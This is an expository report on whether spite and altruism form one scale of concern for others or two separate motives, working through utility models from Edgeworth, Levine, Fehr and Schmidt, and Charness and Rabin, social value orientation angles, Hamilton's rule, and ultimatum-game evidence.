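# Spite and altruism: one scale of concern for others, or two separate motives

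## What it means to ask whether spite is the opposite of altruism

A social preference is a preference about what other people receive, apart from what one receives oneself. The two best-known kinds are altruism and spite. Both involve giving something up, in altruism so that someone else has more and in spite so that someone else has less. Some accounts in economics, psychology and philosophy treat them as the ends of a single scale of concern for others, with indifference in the middle. Others treat them as separate motives, and the same person may have a good deal of both.

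Suppose a person can pay 1 to take 5 away from a stranger, pay 1 to give the stranger 5, or do nothing. If the stranger loses 5, nobody receives it. The two have no history, and the stranger will never learn who decided. Here x is the decision-maker's payoff and y is the stranger's.

An individualist wants x as high as possible and is indifferent to y. Both active options cost 1, so the individualist does nothing. A competitor wants x − y as large as possible. Taking costs the competitor 1 and the stranger 5, which raises x − y by 4, so the competitor takes. An aggressor wants y as low as possible, whatever happens to x, and also takes. Distinguishing the competitor from the aggressor requires a higher cost of taking. If it costs 6 to remove 5, taking lowers x − y by 1, so the competitor stops taking but the aggressor does not.

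The same split appears on the helping side, between people who want the highest total and people who want only the other's good:

| Motive | What the person wants | Paying 1 to move 5 | Paying 6 to move 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruism | highest y | gives | gives |
| Cooperation | highest x + y | gives | does nothing |
| Individualism | highest x | does nothing | does nothing |
| Competition | highest x − y | takes | does nothing |
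| Aggression | lowest y | takes | takes |

MacCrimmon and Messick (1976) defined these motives using sums and differences of payoffs in *A framework for social motives*. They added self-sacrifice, the wish for a low x. A self-sacrificer would be glad to pay the 1 whether the stranger gained or lost 5. Psychologists also speak of a prosocial orientation, which Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024) define in *Wherefore art thou competitors?* as the goal of raising the joint outcome and keeping the gap between the two people's outcomes small.

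Liu and colleagues reserve the word "altruism" for people who maximise the other's outcome. They note that such people rarely appear in economic games, which mostly involve strangers and seldom contain anything, such as suffering, that might call for self-denial. From here on, this report uses the word more widely, counting any positive value placed on the other's outcome, y, as altruism and any negative value as spite. By this definition, pure competitors are spiteful, and so is someone who minds a stranger's good fortune only a little.

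That last person is easy to miss. If they value taking one unit from the stranger at a tenth of a unit of their own payoff, removing 5 units is worth 0.5 to them, so they would not give up 1 unit to do it. They would give up 1 unit to remove 20. Doing nothing in the original choice is therefore weak evidence of indifference, because it shows only that removing five units was not worth giving up one.

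The cost also matters because spite in the strict sense requires harm without material gain. If taking the 5 earned the decision-maker 2, an individualist would take it too, and the harm would be a by-product of making money.

### Three meanings of "spite"

The word covers an act, a trait and a wish, and writers slide from one to another.

The act is the easiest to observe, since someone gave something up and someone else lost by it, but it doesn't show the reason. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. After a rejection, both get nothing. A player who rejects 1 out of 10 gives up 1, and the proposer loses 9. The player may have wanted the proposer to do badly, or may have been responding to a mean offer and would have wished a fairer proposer well. In the three-way choice, the stranger has made no offer, so harming them can't be a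 response to a mean one, though it could still come from boredom or confusion.

Biologists use the word "spite" for a trait. They call a behaviour spiteful if it lowers the lifetime reproductive success of both the individual that performs it and the individual that suffers it. No wish to harm is needed, so a bacterium that bursts and releases a toxin onto its neighbours can qualify. The puzzle is how natural selection could favour such behaviour. Results from money games do not carry over to this question without further argument. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, estimated how spite and altruism are distributed among players and left it to later research to find out why evolution would have produced either.

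A person may wish for another to do badly without ever acting on it. Someone can envy a colleague and quietly enjoy his failure without changing anyone's payoffs. An act of harm can also come from a wish that is mainly about oneself. Competitors, as Liu and colleagues describe them, want outcomes better than other people's, or at least not as bad. A competitor would be just as satisfied to get the same lead by earning more. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write "competition (or spite)", as if the words were interchangeable. That is reasonable as a description of payoffs, because a person who maximises x − y will give up some x to lower y by more, but it is less safe as a description of what the person has in mind.

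Most of the evidence in this field consists of acts, from which researchers infer wishes. The negative value on y falls between an act and a wish, because it summarises a pattern of choices without showing what the chooser felt.

### One scale, types on a scale, or two dimensions

The question of whether spite is the opposite of altruism divides into three hypotheses, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

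On the one-scale view, a single number describes each person: the weight w they place on one unit of y when one unit of x counts as 1. In Levine's model, for example, each player has a coefficient between −1 and 1, and Levine calls the player altruistic, selfish or spiteful depending only on whether it is positive, zero or negative. Coefficients differ between people, but one distribution of them should account for behaviour in quite different kinds of games. Players can still treat opponents differently. In the fuller version of the model, each player has only one coefficient but puts more weight on the income of an opponent they believe is altruistic and less on that of one they believe is spiteful.

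Suppose the three-way choice is split into two separate choices, one between paying 1 to give the stranger 5 and doing nothing, and the other between paying 1 to take 5 from the stranger and doing nothing. The hypothesis rules out anyone who would pay in both, because paying to give requires a weight above 0.2 and paying to take requires a weight below −0.2. The original menu cannot identify such a person because it allows only one pick.

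A weak negative correlation between measures of altruism and spite is compatible with the one-scale view, because the two measures should not correlate at about −1 even if spite is negative altruism. Suppose 100 people all fit the one-scale model perfectly, and 50 would give, 10 would take and 40 would do neither. The correlation between giving and taking in this group is only −0.33, since each question measures only half of the scale. The giving question doesn't distinguish people who would take from people who would do neither, and the taking question doesn't distinguish people who would give from people who would do neither. The rarer spite is, the closer the correlation comes to zero. It is therefore a mistake to report a weak negative correlation as proof of two motives.

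The number of people who say yes to both questions is more informative, and in the example it is zero. If giving and taking were independent, with the same 50 givers and 10 takers, about 5 people in the 100 would do both. A few careless answers could produce a difference that small, so the test needs repeated questions to identify people who reliably say yes to both. If a change in circumstances makes the same group of people both give more and take more, that would also count against a single scale, because a general shift towards kindness or unkindness would push giving and taking in opposite directions.

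People may fall into distinct types along a single scale. Competitors might cluster near w = −1 and individualists near 0, with hardly anybody in between. Gaps in the distribution of measured weights would support this, as would a jump in some other characteristic at the border between the groups. A smooth distribution with one peak would count against distinct types, because any line between "competitors" and "individualists" would then be drawn only for convenience. The measure has to be fine enough to show the difference, since a test that offers three answers will sort any population into three groups.

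Even if the clusters are real, it doesn't follow that harming and helping are separate dimensions. Ice and liquid water differ in kind, yet at a given pressure, temperature alone determines whether water is frozen or liquid. Similarly, competitors could be a natural group with their own habits and still differ from everyone else only in having a low value of w.

Liu and colleagues found that among 8,021 participants from 31 countries and regions, competitors trusted other people less than individualists and prosocials did. Competitors were also less socially mindful, meaning less inclined to leave the next person a choice, for instance by taking one of three red apples rather than the only green one. These findings are a good reason to stop lumping competitors together with individualists. They don't help decide between one dimension and two, because competitors would also come last if trust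 fell steadily with w, the weight a person puts on others' outcomes. A single scale also allows for competitors harming others while individualists neither harm nor give, since it assigns competitors a weight of −1 and individualists a weight of 0.

If spite and altruism are two dimensions, readiness to harm varies independently of readiness to help, and describing a person takes two numbers. The four extreme cases are people who help and never harm, people who harm and never help, people who do neither, and people who do both. A single scale can represent all but the last. This view doesn't require distinct types of people, since both traits could vary smoothly across the population.

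Someone who pays to raise a particular stranger's payoff and then pays to lower it, from the same starting point and for no new reason, seems more confused than complex. The hypothesis that a person can be both altruistic and spiteful makes better sense as a claim about different circumstances, in which the same person gives readily to someone in trouble and takes readily from someone who is doing well. Evidence of this pattern is harder to interpret, because a dislike of inequality could explain it more simply. MacCrimmon and Messick allowed for conditional motives, which change according to whether the decision-maker is ahead or behind. A person who dislikes gaps in either direction will help when ahead and harm when behind, and so has two weights, one for each situation. Whether these weights make two dimensions depends on how they are related across people. If those who give most when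 ahead also take most when behind, one number is enough again, but it measures dislike of inequality and does not run from spite to altruism. The case for two dimensions holds only if the two weights vary separately.

To support the two-dimensional view, the data must show that some people reliably both help and harm others, and that a dislike of inequality does not explain this pattern. Ideally, the data would also show that some influence changes people's readiness to do one without changing their readiness to do the other. Experiments must also account for participants who press buttons just because the buttons are there, since they will appear both generous and spiteful. It would count against the view if everything that predicts more helping also predicts less harming, about as strongly as the rarity of harm allows.

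### Where the two pictures come from

The view that spite and altruism are separate motives is the older of the two. Writing on the basis of morality around 1840, Arthur Schopenhauer traced all human action to three motives: egoism, which desires one's own good; malice, which desires another's suffering; and compassion, which desires another's good. He held that everyone has all three, in very unequal proportions. He noticed that malice, like compassion and unlike egoism, is of no use to the person who acts on it. An egoist harms others as a means to his own gain, and would give up as little to take revenge on his enemies as to help his friends. A malicious person wants the harm itself and may accept a loss as large as the one he inflicts, which is a price of harm of 1 in the terms used here.

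Schopenhauer also gave the two motives different triggers. He thought that another person's suffering arouses our compassion, while their success leaves us indifferent or makes us envious. This roughly describes a person who is both altruistic and spiteful.

However, he thought that these motives affect one another. On his account, the first effect of compassion is to keep a person from doing harm out of egoism or malice. This makes it hard to settle the question by watching choices. If compassion and malice oppose each other, a single choice shows only which was stronger and perhaps by how much. A man whose strong compassion exactly cancels his strong malice does nothing when offered the three-way choice, and so does a man who has neither, so a single measurement gives both a weight of zero. To tell them apart, one would have to change something that affects only one of the motives, for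 example by letting the stranger be visibly in pain, and see whose choice changes.

The idea of measuring concern for others with a single number comes from economics. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) considered two parties to a bargain with utilities P and Π and suggested that the first might aim, in a calm moment, at P + λΠ, where λ is a coefficient of sympathy. He was arguing against the moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who had divided the pursuit of happiness into an egoistic and a universal method. Edgeworth thought that most people fall between the two. For them a neighbour's happiness "counts for a fraction", and the fraction shrinks with social distance. In his account, two purely selfish parties can settle anywhere on the contract curve, a range of points at which neither can gain unless the other loses. The range narrows as their coefficients of sympathy grow, and at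 full sympathy only the settlement with the greatest total happiness remains.

Edgeworth's fraction runs from zero, for egoism, to one, for utilitarianism. It leaves out people who would pay to make a neighbour worse off. Levine's range, from −1 to 1, includes them, but it treats hostility as the same quantity as sympathy with a minus sign. The algebra of sympathy does not imply this. It is an empirical claim, and one can overlook that because the extension is so simple to write down.

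Psychologists arrived at the problem through experiments. According to Liu and colleagues, Messick and McClintock's 1968 work on two-person games found three common orientations: prosocial, individualistic and competitive. Later research on social value orientation (a person's stable preference over divisions between self and other) built on these. Listed this way, the orientations suggest separate types, but when they are drawn as directions in a plane, with one's own payoff on one axis and the other person's on the other, they look like points along a single arc.

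Eight years later, MacCrimmon and Messick doubted that any one simple form would be enough. They judged linear combinations of motives, such as x + w·y, interesting but too restrictive, and proposed other forms, including lexicographic ones, in which one aim takes absolute priority and the next only breaks ties. For example, a person might put their own payoff first and consider the stranger's only when their own is the same either way. If the tie-breaker is hostile, this person refuses to pay 1 to take 5, or even 5,000, from the stranger, but takes the 5 when it is free. No weight describes this exactly, since any negative w would justify paying 1 for a large enough loss to the other.

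## The models as formulas, and where they cannot be told apart

Most models of social preferences do use weights, and the simplest uses only one. A person with weight w on the other's payoff chooses the option with the highest value of

U = x + w·y

If one option gives the decision-maker Δx more than the alternative and the other person Δy more, the decision-maker prefers it when Δx + w·Δy is above zero. Each choice therefore shows only whether the person's w is above or below one value, −Δx/Δy. In the three-way choice, that value is 0.2 for giving and −0.2 for taking. It would be 0 for taking 5 without giving anything up. The weight also sets the most a person will give up of their own payoff for each unit the other loses. With w = −0.3, that is 0.3 units.

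In the fuller version of Levine's model, a player with coefficient a, facing an opponent whose coefficient they believe to be b, places on that opponent's income a weight of

w = (a + λ·b) / (1 + λ)

Here λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the opponent's character counts. With λ = 0.5, a mildly altruistic player (a = 0.2) who meets a spiteful opponent (b = −0.7) puts a weight of −0.1 on the opponent's payoff, and would pay 1 to reduce that payoff by anything over 10. Since a and b both lie between −1 and 1, so does the weight.

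### One weight written as an angle

Psychologists often express the same idea as a direction. In 1973 Griesinger and Livingston described a geometric model of choice in experimental games, in which one parameter gives the relative weights on a player's own outcome and the other player's. If that parameter is an angle θ, the utility is

U = cos(θ)·x + sin(θ)·y

When θ is between −90 and 90 degrees, cos(θ) is positive, so dividing the whole formula by it doesn't change any choice. This gives x + tan(θ)·y, so in this range the angle model is equivalent to the one-weight model with w = tan(θ).

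| Angle | Weight w | Motive | Highest price of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1 | cooperation | none |
| 11.3° | 0.2 | mild altruism | none |
| 0° | 0 | individualism | 0 |
| −11.3° | −0.2 | mild spite | 0.2 |
| −45° | −1 | competition | 1 |
| −63.4° | −2 | strong spite | 2 |
| −90° | no finite value | aggression | no limit |

The new labels keep everyone in the same order but change the distances between them. Two people at 0 and 80 degrees have an average angle of 40 degrees, which corresponds to a weight of 0.84, but their average weight is 2.84. Group means and correlations can therefore differ between the two versions even though both predict the same choices.

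Taking the tangent of a test score is also a mistake. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, calculate an angle from a person's average allocations on six items that cover only part of the circle. A perfectly consistent competitor scores −16.26 degrees, which has a tangent of −0.29, but a pure competitor's weight is −1.

In the other half of the circle, the weight on one's own payoff is negative, so people want less for themselves. At the boundaries, 90 and −90 degrees, a person cares only about raising or lowering the other's payoff, respectively. The martyr, at 135 degrees, wants to lose and wants the other to gain. The masochist, at 180 degrees, wants only to lose, like MacCrimmon and Messick's self-sacrificer, and the sadomasochist, at −135 degrees, wants both to lose. A weight alone cannot describe these people, because the tangent of the angle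 is 1 for both the sadomasochist and a cooperator at 45 degrees, although the two rank every pair of outcomes in opposite order.

Martyrs, masochists and sadomasochists matter little in practice. In *The Geometry of Distributional Preferences and a Non-Parametric Identification Approach*, Kerschbamer (2015) writes that he knows of no study in which more than 5% of subjects fall into these three groups combined.

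### Wanting to be ahead

Relative-payoff concern is the wish to have more than others, on top of the wish to have more. With k for its strength, the utility is

U = x + k·(x − y)

Multiplying out gives (1 + k)·x − k·y, and dividing by 1 + k gives

U = x − [k/(1 + k)]·y

This is the one-weight model with w = −k/(1 + k). A k of 0.25 gives a weight of −0.2, a k of 1 gives −0.5 and a k of 9 gives −0.9. As k grows, the weight approaches −1 but never reaches it. A weight of exactly −1 describes a pure competitor, who cares only about the lead. Charness and Rabin (1999), in *Social Preferences*, write competitive preferences more directly as x − t·y, with t between 0 and 1, and connect them with the psychology of status. Their t equals k/(1 + k).

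The conversion also works in reverse. A person with a weight of −0.2 may want the stranger to have less, or may want a lead over the stranger and value each unit of it at a quarter of a unit of income. Either motive leads to the same choice between any two divisions of money, so no number of two-person choices can reveal which one the person has. Kerschbamer therefore puts spiteful, competitive and status-seeking people in one type, since their well-being falls as the other's payoff rises.

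The exception is a price of harm of 1 or more. Suppose a person can give up 3 to make a stranger lose 3. The gap between them stays the same and the person is 3 poorer, so someone who values both income and being ahead has no reason to do it. If the harm costs more than the stranger loses, the person also falls further behind. Only someone with a weight below −1 would want to make such a purchase; at a price of exactly 1, someone with a weight of −1 would be indifferent. Caring about money and liking to be ahead therefore cannot explain Schopenhauer's malicious man, who will accept a loss as large as the one he inflicts.

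Someone who pays 2 to remove 1 from another person must want that person to lose, though they may also like to be ahead. If they will pay no more than 0.5, the test doesn't show which of the two motives they have.

Yet the models tend to leave out the range where the test would work. Levine excludes weights of −1 and below because he assumes that no player cares more about others' payoffs, positively or negatively, than about his own. Kerschbamer assumes that everyone prefers a larger equal division to a smaller one, such as 6 each to 5 each. In the one-weight model, moving from 5 each to 6 each changes utility by 1 + w, so this assumption requires w to be above −1. He acknowledges that the assumption rules out extreme forms of spite. Experimenters can look for the people these assumptions exclude by varying the price of harm.

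### Choices that reveal nothing about spite

In a constant-sum game, x and y always add up to the same total, C. Putting C − x in place of y turns the one-weight utility into

U = (1 − w)·x + w·C

The last term is the same whatever the person does, so anybody with w below 1 takes as much as possible. A spiteful person with a weight of −0.9, an individualist and an altruist with a weight of 0.9 all behave alike. The altruist would like the other to have more, but values a unit at 1 when keeping it and at only 0.9 when giving it away. At w = 1 every division is equally good, and above 1 the person gives everything away.

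In the usual dictator game, one player divides a fixed sum with a passive recipient. A player who keeps all of it may be hostile, indifferent or fairly well disposed towards the recipient. The one-weight model also has trouble explaining even splits. Kerschbamer notes that a sizeable fraction of dictators give away exactly half and very few give more, but the model can produce an even split only from people whose weight is exactly 1, and they would be just as content with any other split.

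One of the six main items in the test by Murphy and colleagues is also constant-sum. Its options run from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other to 50 for oneself and 100 for the other. People who maximise joint gain are indifferent between these options, so even perfectly consistent joint-gain maximisers can score anywhere from 37.09 to 52.91 degrees.

To detect spite, a researcher needs options in which x and y rise or fall together, because the point a choice marks on the scale, −Δx/Δy, is negative only when Δx and Δy have the same sign. A choice between 10 each and 9 for oneself with 5 for the other marks −0.2. A choice between 10 each and 9 each marks −1, and it is the simplest way to check whether someone would give up 1 to take 1 from the other.

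Levine also discusses what happens to money that players destroy, which normally goes back to the experimenter. If players felt about the experimenter as they feel about one another, every such game would be constant-sum with the experimenter as a third party. A spiteful player would then gain nothing by destroying a stranger's money, because the experimenter would receive it and the player would feel the same spite toward the experimenter. Levine assumes that players place no value on what the experimenter keeps and treat the money as thrown away. He suggests controlling for this by paying all undistributed money to one extra participant who takes no other part. Under his theory, that should change how people play.

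### What happens in larger groups

With more than two people, a person who cares about relative payoff needs something to compare with. If it is the average payoff of the others, the utility is x − t·(average of the others). In a group of n people the average divides by n − 1, so each other person carries a weight of only

w = −t/(n − 1)

In terms of k, with the weight on one's own payoff again set to 1, this is −k/[(1 + k)(n − 1)]. Levine's model adds up the other players' incomes, so the weight on each person does not depend on how many others there are.

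Suppose a person with t = 0.5 can pay 1 to take 5 from one stranger, which they will do only if their weight on the stranger is below −0.2. In a group of two, the weight is −0.5, so they pay. If two more strangers join, the weight shrinks to −0.17 and they no longer pay. A spiteful person who gives each individual a weight of −0.5 regardless of group size would pay in both groups.

The predictions reverse when one payment harms everyone else at once. Suppose that in a group of 11, a person can pay 2 to take 1 from each of the ten others. This lowers the others' average by 1, which is worth 0.5 to someone who compares themselves with the average, so they refuse. The same harm is worth 5 to someone with individual spite, so they pay.

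This difference makes group size a useful second test, and it works at prices below 1. It does not identify the motive by itself, though, because it only shows whether concern for each person shrinks as people are added. A person with no interest in rank might have a limited amount of ill will and spread it over everyone present, and their weights would shrink in the same way.

### Separate weights for being ahead and being behind

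The best-known model with two weights comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). They start from a person who dislikes unequal outcomes, in either direction. For two people the utility is

U = x − α·(y − x) when behind

U = x − β·(x − y) when ahead

They assume that α is at least as large as β, so that having less hurts at least as much as having more, and that β lies between 0 and 1. Rearranging each line as before gives one weight for each position:

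w = −α/(1 + α) when behind

w = β/(1 − β) when ahead

The first of these is the relative-payoff formula with α in place of k. While behind, a person who hates inequality therefore cannot be distinguished from one who wants to win or one who is mildly spiteful. In Fehr and Schmidt's own example, a person with α = 4 will give up $1 to cut the other's payoff by $1.25. The price of harm is then 0.8, and it stays below 1 for any value of α.

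The difference appears when the same people are ahead. A person with β = 0.5 then has a weight of 1 and is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. With a higher β, a dictator who has the whole sum gives away half and then stops, because giving more would put them behind, where the weight is negative. This explains the even splits that a single weight could not.

A competitor would have a negative β. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but exclude them because they have almost no effect on the equilibrium in the experiments the model is meant to explain. A reader who treats the model as a list of possible motives could easily miss that it excludes competitors by assumption.

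Two choices help separate inequality-averse people from competitive ones. Charness and Rabin report an experiment by Charness and Grosskopf in which people chose between divisions that left their own payoff at 600 pesetas. About 33% preferred that the other person get 600 rather than 900, which either inequality aversion or competitiveness could explain. About 11% preferred that the other person get 400 rather than 600, which only competitiveness explains. Charness and Rabin infer that about a third of the people who had lowered the payoff of someone ahead of them were competitive.

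In the later version of their work, Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), let both weights take either sign:

U = (1 − ρ)·x + ρ·y when ahead

U = (1 − σ)·x + σ·y when behind

Their σ equals −α and their ρ equals β. Preferences are competitive when both values are negative, and averse to differences when ρ is positive and σ is negative. When both are positive and ρ is larger, they describe what they call social-welfare preferences, a wish to help everyone, especially whoever has less. Because the two weights in each line add up to 1, a more negative σ also raises the weight on own payoff. The converted weight σ/(1 − σ) therefore stays above −1, so this model cannot represent a price of harm of 1 either.

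Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013), in *Reciprocity as an individual difference*, give an example of a utility function that looks different. It has a general weight g on the other's payoff and a dislike d of any gap:

U = x + g·y − d·|x − y|

This too yields one weight for each position, and with g below −1 it can represent strong spite.

| Model | w when ahead | w when behind |
|---|---|---|
| One weight | w | w |
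| Relative payoff | −k/(1 + k) | −k/(1 + k) |
| Fehr and Schmidt | β/(1 − β) | −α/(1 + α) |
| Charness and Rabin | ρ/(1 − ρ) | σ/(1 − σ) |
| Ackermann and colleagues | (g + d)/(1 − d) | (g − d)/(1 + d) |

The same pair of weights can support quite different descriptions of a person. *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combines 85 estimates from 26 articles and finds a mean α of 0.426 and a mean β of 0.290. Someone with those values has a weight of about −0.30 when behind and 0.41 when ahead, which sounds like moderate spite and moderate altruism in one person. In the form on the last line of the table, the same values become a general weight of −0.06 and a dislike of gaps of 0.34. That sounds like someone who is almost indifferent to others and merely dislikes inequality, although the person's choices are the same.

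For this reason, a second weight does not by itself establish a second motive. The two weights apply in different circumstances, and in each circumstance the person still has a single weight. The test is whether the two weights vary separately across people. Nunnari and Pozzi find a correlation between α and β that is indistinguishable from zero, but they calculate it across published estimates, many of which pool all the subjects of a study, so it does not show how the two weights are related within individuals.

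Kerschbamer drops the formulas and keeps only the signs. A person can be benevolent, neutral or malevolent in each position, which makes nine types:

| | Malevolent when ahead | Neutral when ahead | Benevolent when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benevolent when behind** | equality averse | kiss-up | altruistic |
| **Neutral when behind** | kick-down | selfish | maximin |
| **Malevolent when behind** | spiteful | envious | inequality averse |

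"Maximin" describes a person who wants to raise the lowest payoff. The names for these types are less settled than the signs that define them. Nunnari and Pozzi use "altruistic" for someone who is benevolent when behind and neutral when ahead, a type Kerschbamer calls "kiss-up". They describe the type he calls altruistic as having efficiency concerns.

People's concern for others also depends on more than whether they are ahead or behind. Charness and Rabin's 1999 paper describes an experiment by Offerman in which a first move hurt the second player, leaving the first player with 11 guilders and the second with 6. The second player could then pay 1 guilder to raise or lower the first player's payoff by 4, so the choice shows whether the weight on that payoff is above 0.25, below −0.25 or in between. When chance had made the first move, 17% paid to harm, 58% did nothing and 25% paid to help.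 When the first player had chosen it, 83% paid to harm and nobody paid to help. The payoffs and positions were the same in both cases, so no fixed pair of weights can account for the change. Fehr and Schmidt's model also cannot explain the 25% who helped someone already ahead of them.

Charness and Rabin handle this with a third parameter, which they subtract from both ρ and σ when the other person has misbehaved. A person still has one weight at any moment, but provocation lowers it. Someone with σ = 0.1 normally has a weight of 0.11 when behind and would do nothing in Offerman's experiment. Subtracting 0.5 from σ after a deliberate injury lowers the weight to −0.29, low enough that the person would pay to harm the other.

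### Separate weights for helping and harming

A model with two dimensions in the stricter sense has to value helping and harming separately from the same position. One way to write it is

U = x + h·(units given) + s·(units taken away)

where the person counts units from whatever the other had at the start. On a single scale s is simply −h, since taking one unit is the reverse of giving one. If h and s are free to vary, both can be 0.3, which describes someone who pays both to give and to take.

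A single scale also cannot describe a much more ordinary person, who is not very generous but strongly dislikes doing harm (h = 0.1, s = −0.5). Suppose this person has 10, a stranger has 30, and the person can receive 1 for taking 5 away from the stranger. They refuse, which leaves the division at 10 and 30. Now suppose they have 11, the stranger has 25, and they can pay 1 to give the stranger 5. They refuse again, which leaves 11 and 25. The person had the same two possible outcomes both times but ended up with a different one each time.

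No model based only on final payoffs can reproduce this, whether it has one weight or two, because in such a model a person ranks 10 and 30 against 11 and 25 the same way however those outcomes come about. Kerschbamer defines distributional preferences by this independence. Plain reluctance to act would produce the same pattern, so a researcher would need comparison choices in which acting affects only the decision-maker. If the pattern still appeared after that check, it would show that harming and helping need separate parameters, but not that the person has any spite.

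### Hamilton's rule

Biology has an equation that seems to put altruism and spite back on one scale. According to the rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, natural selection favours a behaviour when

r·b − c > 0

Here c is the cost to the actor and b the benefit to the recipient, both in lifetime reproductive success. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the actor's genes. For altruism, c and b are both positive, so the recipient must be related closely enough for r to exceed c/b. For spite, b is negative because the recipient loses. Since c is still positive, rb − c can exceed zero only if r is also negative, which means the victim must be less likely than average to carry the gene behind the behaviour.

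A bacterium that bursts and poisons its neighbours can meet this condition. If the gene for the toxin comes with a gene for immunity, the toxin spares the cell's relatives and kills competitors that lack both genes, which leaves the relatives more room to grow. One can describe the act as spite towards the victims or as altruism towards the survivors, depending on whom one counts as the recipient.

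Negative relatedness also arises without kin recognition when the population is small. An individual is fully related to itself, so if average relatedness in a population of N is zero, its relatedness to the others must average slightly below zero, at −1/(N − 1). Relative fitness gives the same number. Suppose a single mutant gives up c of its own success to reduce one other individual's success by B. The average success of the others falls by B/(N − 1), and the mutant does better relative to them if this exceeds c. B must therefore be more than 4 times c in a population of 5, and more than 999 times c in a population of 1,000, which leaves little scope for spite towards random members. A pure competitor who compares their own outcome with the average of the others puts exactly this weight, −1/(N − 1), on each of them.

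Hamilton's rule has the same form as the one-weight model, with relatedness, r, in place of the weight, w. But w describes a person's preferences, while r describes how genes are distributed between an actor and a recipient, so the same individual has a different r towards a sibling, a cousin and a stranger. Hamilton's rule also measures payoffs in descendants, and an anonymous choice over a few coins has no obvious effect on how many descendants anyone has.

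Hamilton's rule gives a condition for a behaviour to spread but does not specify the mechanism that produces it. One equation can describe the heat a body must lose or gain to stay near one temperature, but sweating and shivering are separate mechanisms, and a drug can block one without the other. An animal might likewise help in response to the smell of its nest and attack in response to an unfamiliar smell, with different genes and circuits behind each response. Some individuals could then have strong tendencies to do both. Another species might have a single system that turns every cue into a degree of liking or disliking. Behaviour produced by either arrangement could satisfy Hamilton's rule, so only evidence about how helping and harming vary within and between individuals can show which one a species has.

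## What fitted utility functions show

Researchers fit a utility function by finding the weights that best explain people's choices. If one weight explains the choices badly, extra parameters will improve the fit, but the improvement does not by itself show that helping and harming are separate motives. The same people may weigh others differently when they are behind or when someone has provoked them. People may also vary more along one scale than the researchers allowed for.

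### A fixed weight fails in the ultimatum game

In public goods games, people give up money so that a group gains more, which suggests that they put a positive weight on others' payoffs. But the weight seems to be negative in the ultimatum game, where people turn down money so that the proposer loses more. Levine's single distribution of coefficients is meant to explain both results.

His ultimatum data came from experiments that Roth and colleagues had run in four countries. He used only the last of ten rounds, when players had had time to learn, scaled the sum to $10 and sorted 130 demands into three groups:

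| Proposer demands | Share of proposers | Responders who accept |
|---|---|---|
| about $5 | 28% | 100% |
| about $6 | 52% | 82% |
| about $7 or more | 20% | 65% |

Levine assumed that altruistic players demand $5, "normal" players $6 and spiteful players $7, so the share of players making each demand is also the share of that type. Responders are the same mix of types. About a fifth of them reject a $6 demand, and he took these to be the spiteful players. The 65% who accept a $7 demand would then be all the altruists and about 71% of the normal players. Since normal players have identical preferences, they can split like this only if they are indifferent between accepting and rejecting the $7 demand.

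Suppose first that each player has one fixed weight w, which is the case λ = 0 in his formula. Accepting a $7 demand leaves the responder with 3 and the proposer with 7, and rejecting it leaves both with nothing. For a normal player to be indifferent,

3 + 7w = 0

so w is −3/7, or about −0.43. But normal players are also the proposers who ask for $6. Levine worked out what each demand is worth to a proposer with this weight, using an acceptance rate of 80% for $6 and 65% for $7:

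$6 demand: 0.80 × (6 − 4 × 3/7) = $3.43

$7 demand: 0.65 × (7 − 3 × 3/7) = $3.71

Normal players should demand $7, but they demand $6. With these acceptance rates, a proposer prefers to demand $6 only if their weight is −0.2 or higher. Normal players therefore act as if their weight were −0.43 when they respond to demands and at least −0.2 when they make them. Levine tried several other distributions of fixed weights, but none solved this problem.

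The proof assumes that proposers care only about the average value of a demand. The $7 demand is riskier, and a moderate dislike of risk would lead normal players to ask for $6 even with a weight of −3/7. For example, raising the amounts in brackets to the power 0.7 is enough to reverse the ranking. Levine dismisses this possibility because the sums are so small. This is reasonable, but some experiments have found their subjects averse to risk, which weakens the ultimatum data as evidence against a fixed weight. Offerman's experiment is stronger evidence, because far more players paid to harm the other player when that player had chosen to hurt them than when the harm was due to chance.

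### Levine's three types

Levine's solution was to set λ above zero, so that the weight, (a + λ·b)/(1 + λ), depends partly on the opponent's believed coefficient, b. He settled on λ = 0.45 and these values:

| Type | Share | Coefficient | As proposer | As responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 28% | 0.29 | asks for $5 | accepts $5, $6 and $7 |
| Normal | 52% | −0.22 | asks for $6 | accepts $6, indifferent at $7 |
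| Spiteful | 20% | −0.9 | asks for $7 | accepts only $5 |

In this model a demand reveals the proposer's type. A normal player who faces a $7 demand concludes that the proposer is spiteful, and their weight on the proposer becomes (−0.22 − 0.45 × 0.9)/1.45 = −0.43, the value needed to explain the rejections. Normal proposers know that only altruistic and normal responders will accept a $6 demand, and their weight on this friendlier group is about −0.16. The $6 demand is worth $4.27 to them and the $7 demand $4.25, so the model fits by only two cents.

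The best-known one-scale model therefore lets the weight vary without adding a second dimension. Each player still has a single coefficient, and λ is the same for everyone. The weight changes with what the opponent has just revealed about themselves.

The ultimatum data are consistent with a range of values for these coefficients. The normal coefficient has to lie between about −0.30 and −0.10 and the spiteful one below −0.73, but Levine found fits with altruistic coefficients anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90. He took the altruistic coefficient of 0.29 from the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to grab or pass. The player who grabs gets 80% of the money and the other gets 20%. Each pass doubles the total.

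In the version that McKelvey and Palfrey ran, each player has at most two moves. At the last move, player 2 can take $3.20 and leave player 1 $0.80, or pass, which gives player 2 $1.60 and player 1 $6.40. Passing costs player 2 $1.60 and gains player 1 $5.60, so player 2 would pass only with a weight of at least 2/7, or about 0.29, on player 1's money. Of the players who reached this move, 18% passed. Levine concluded that altruists must be just about indifferent here, and used this to set their coefficient.

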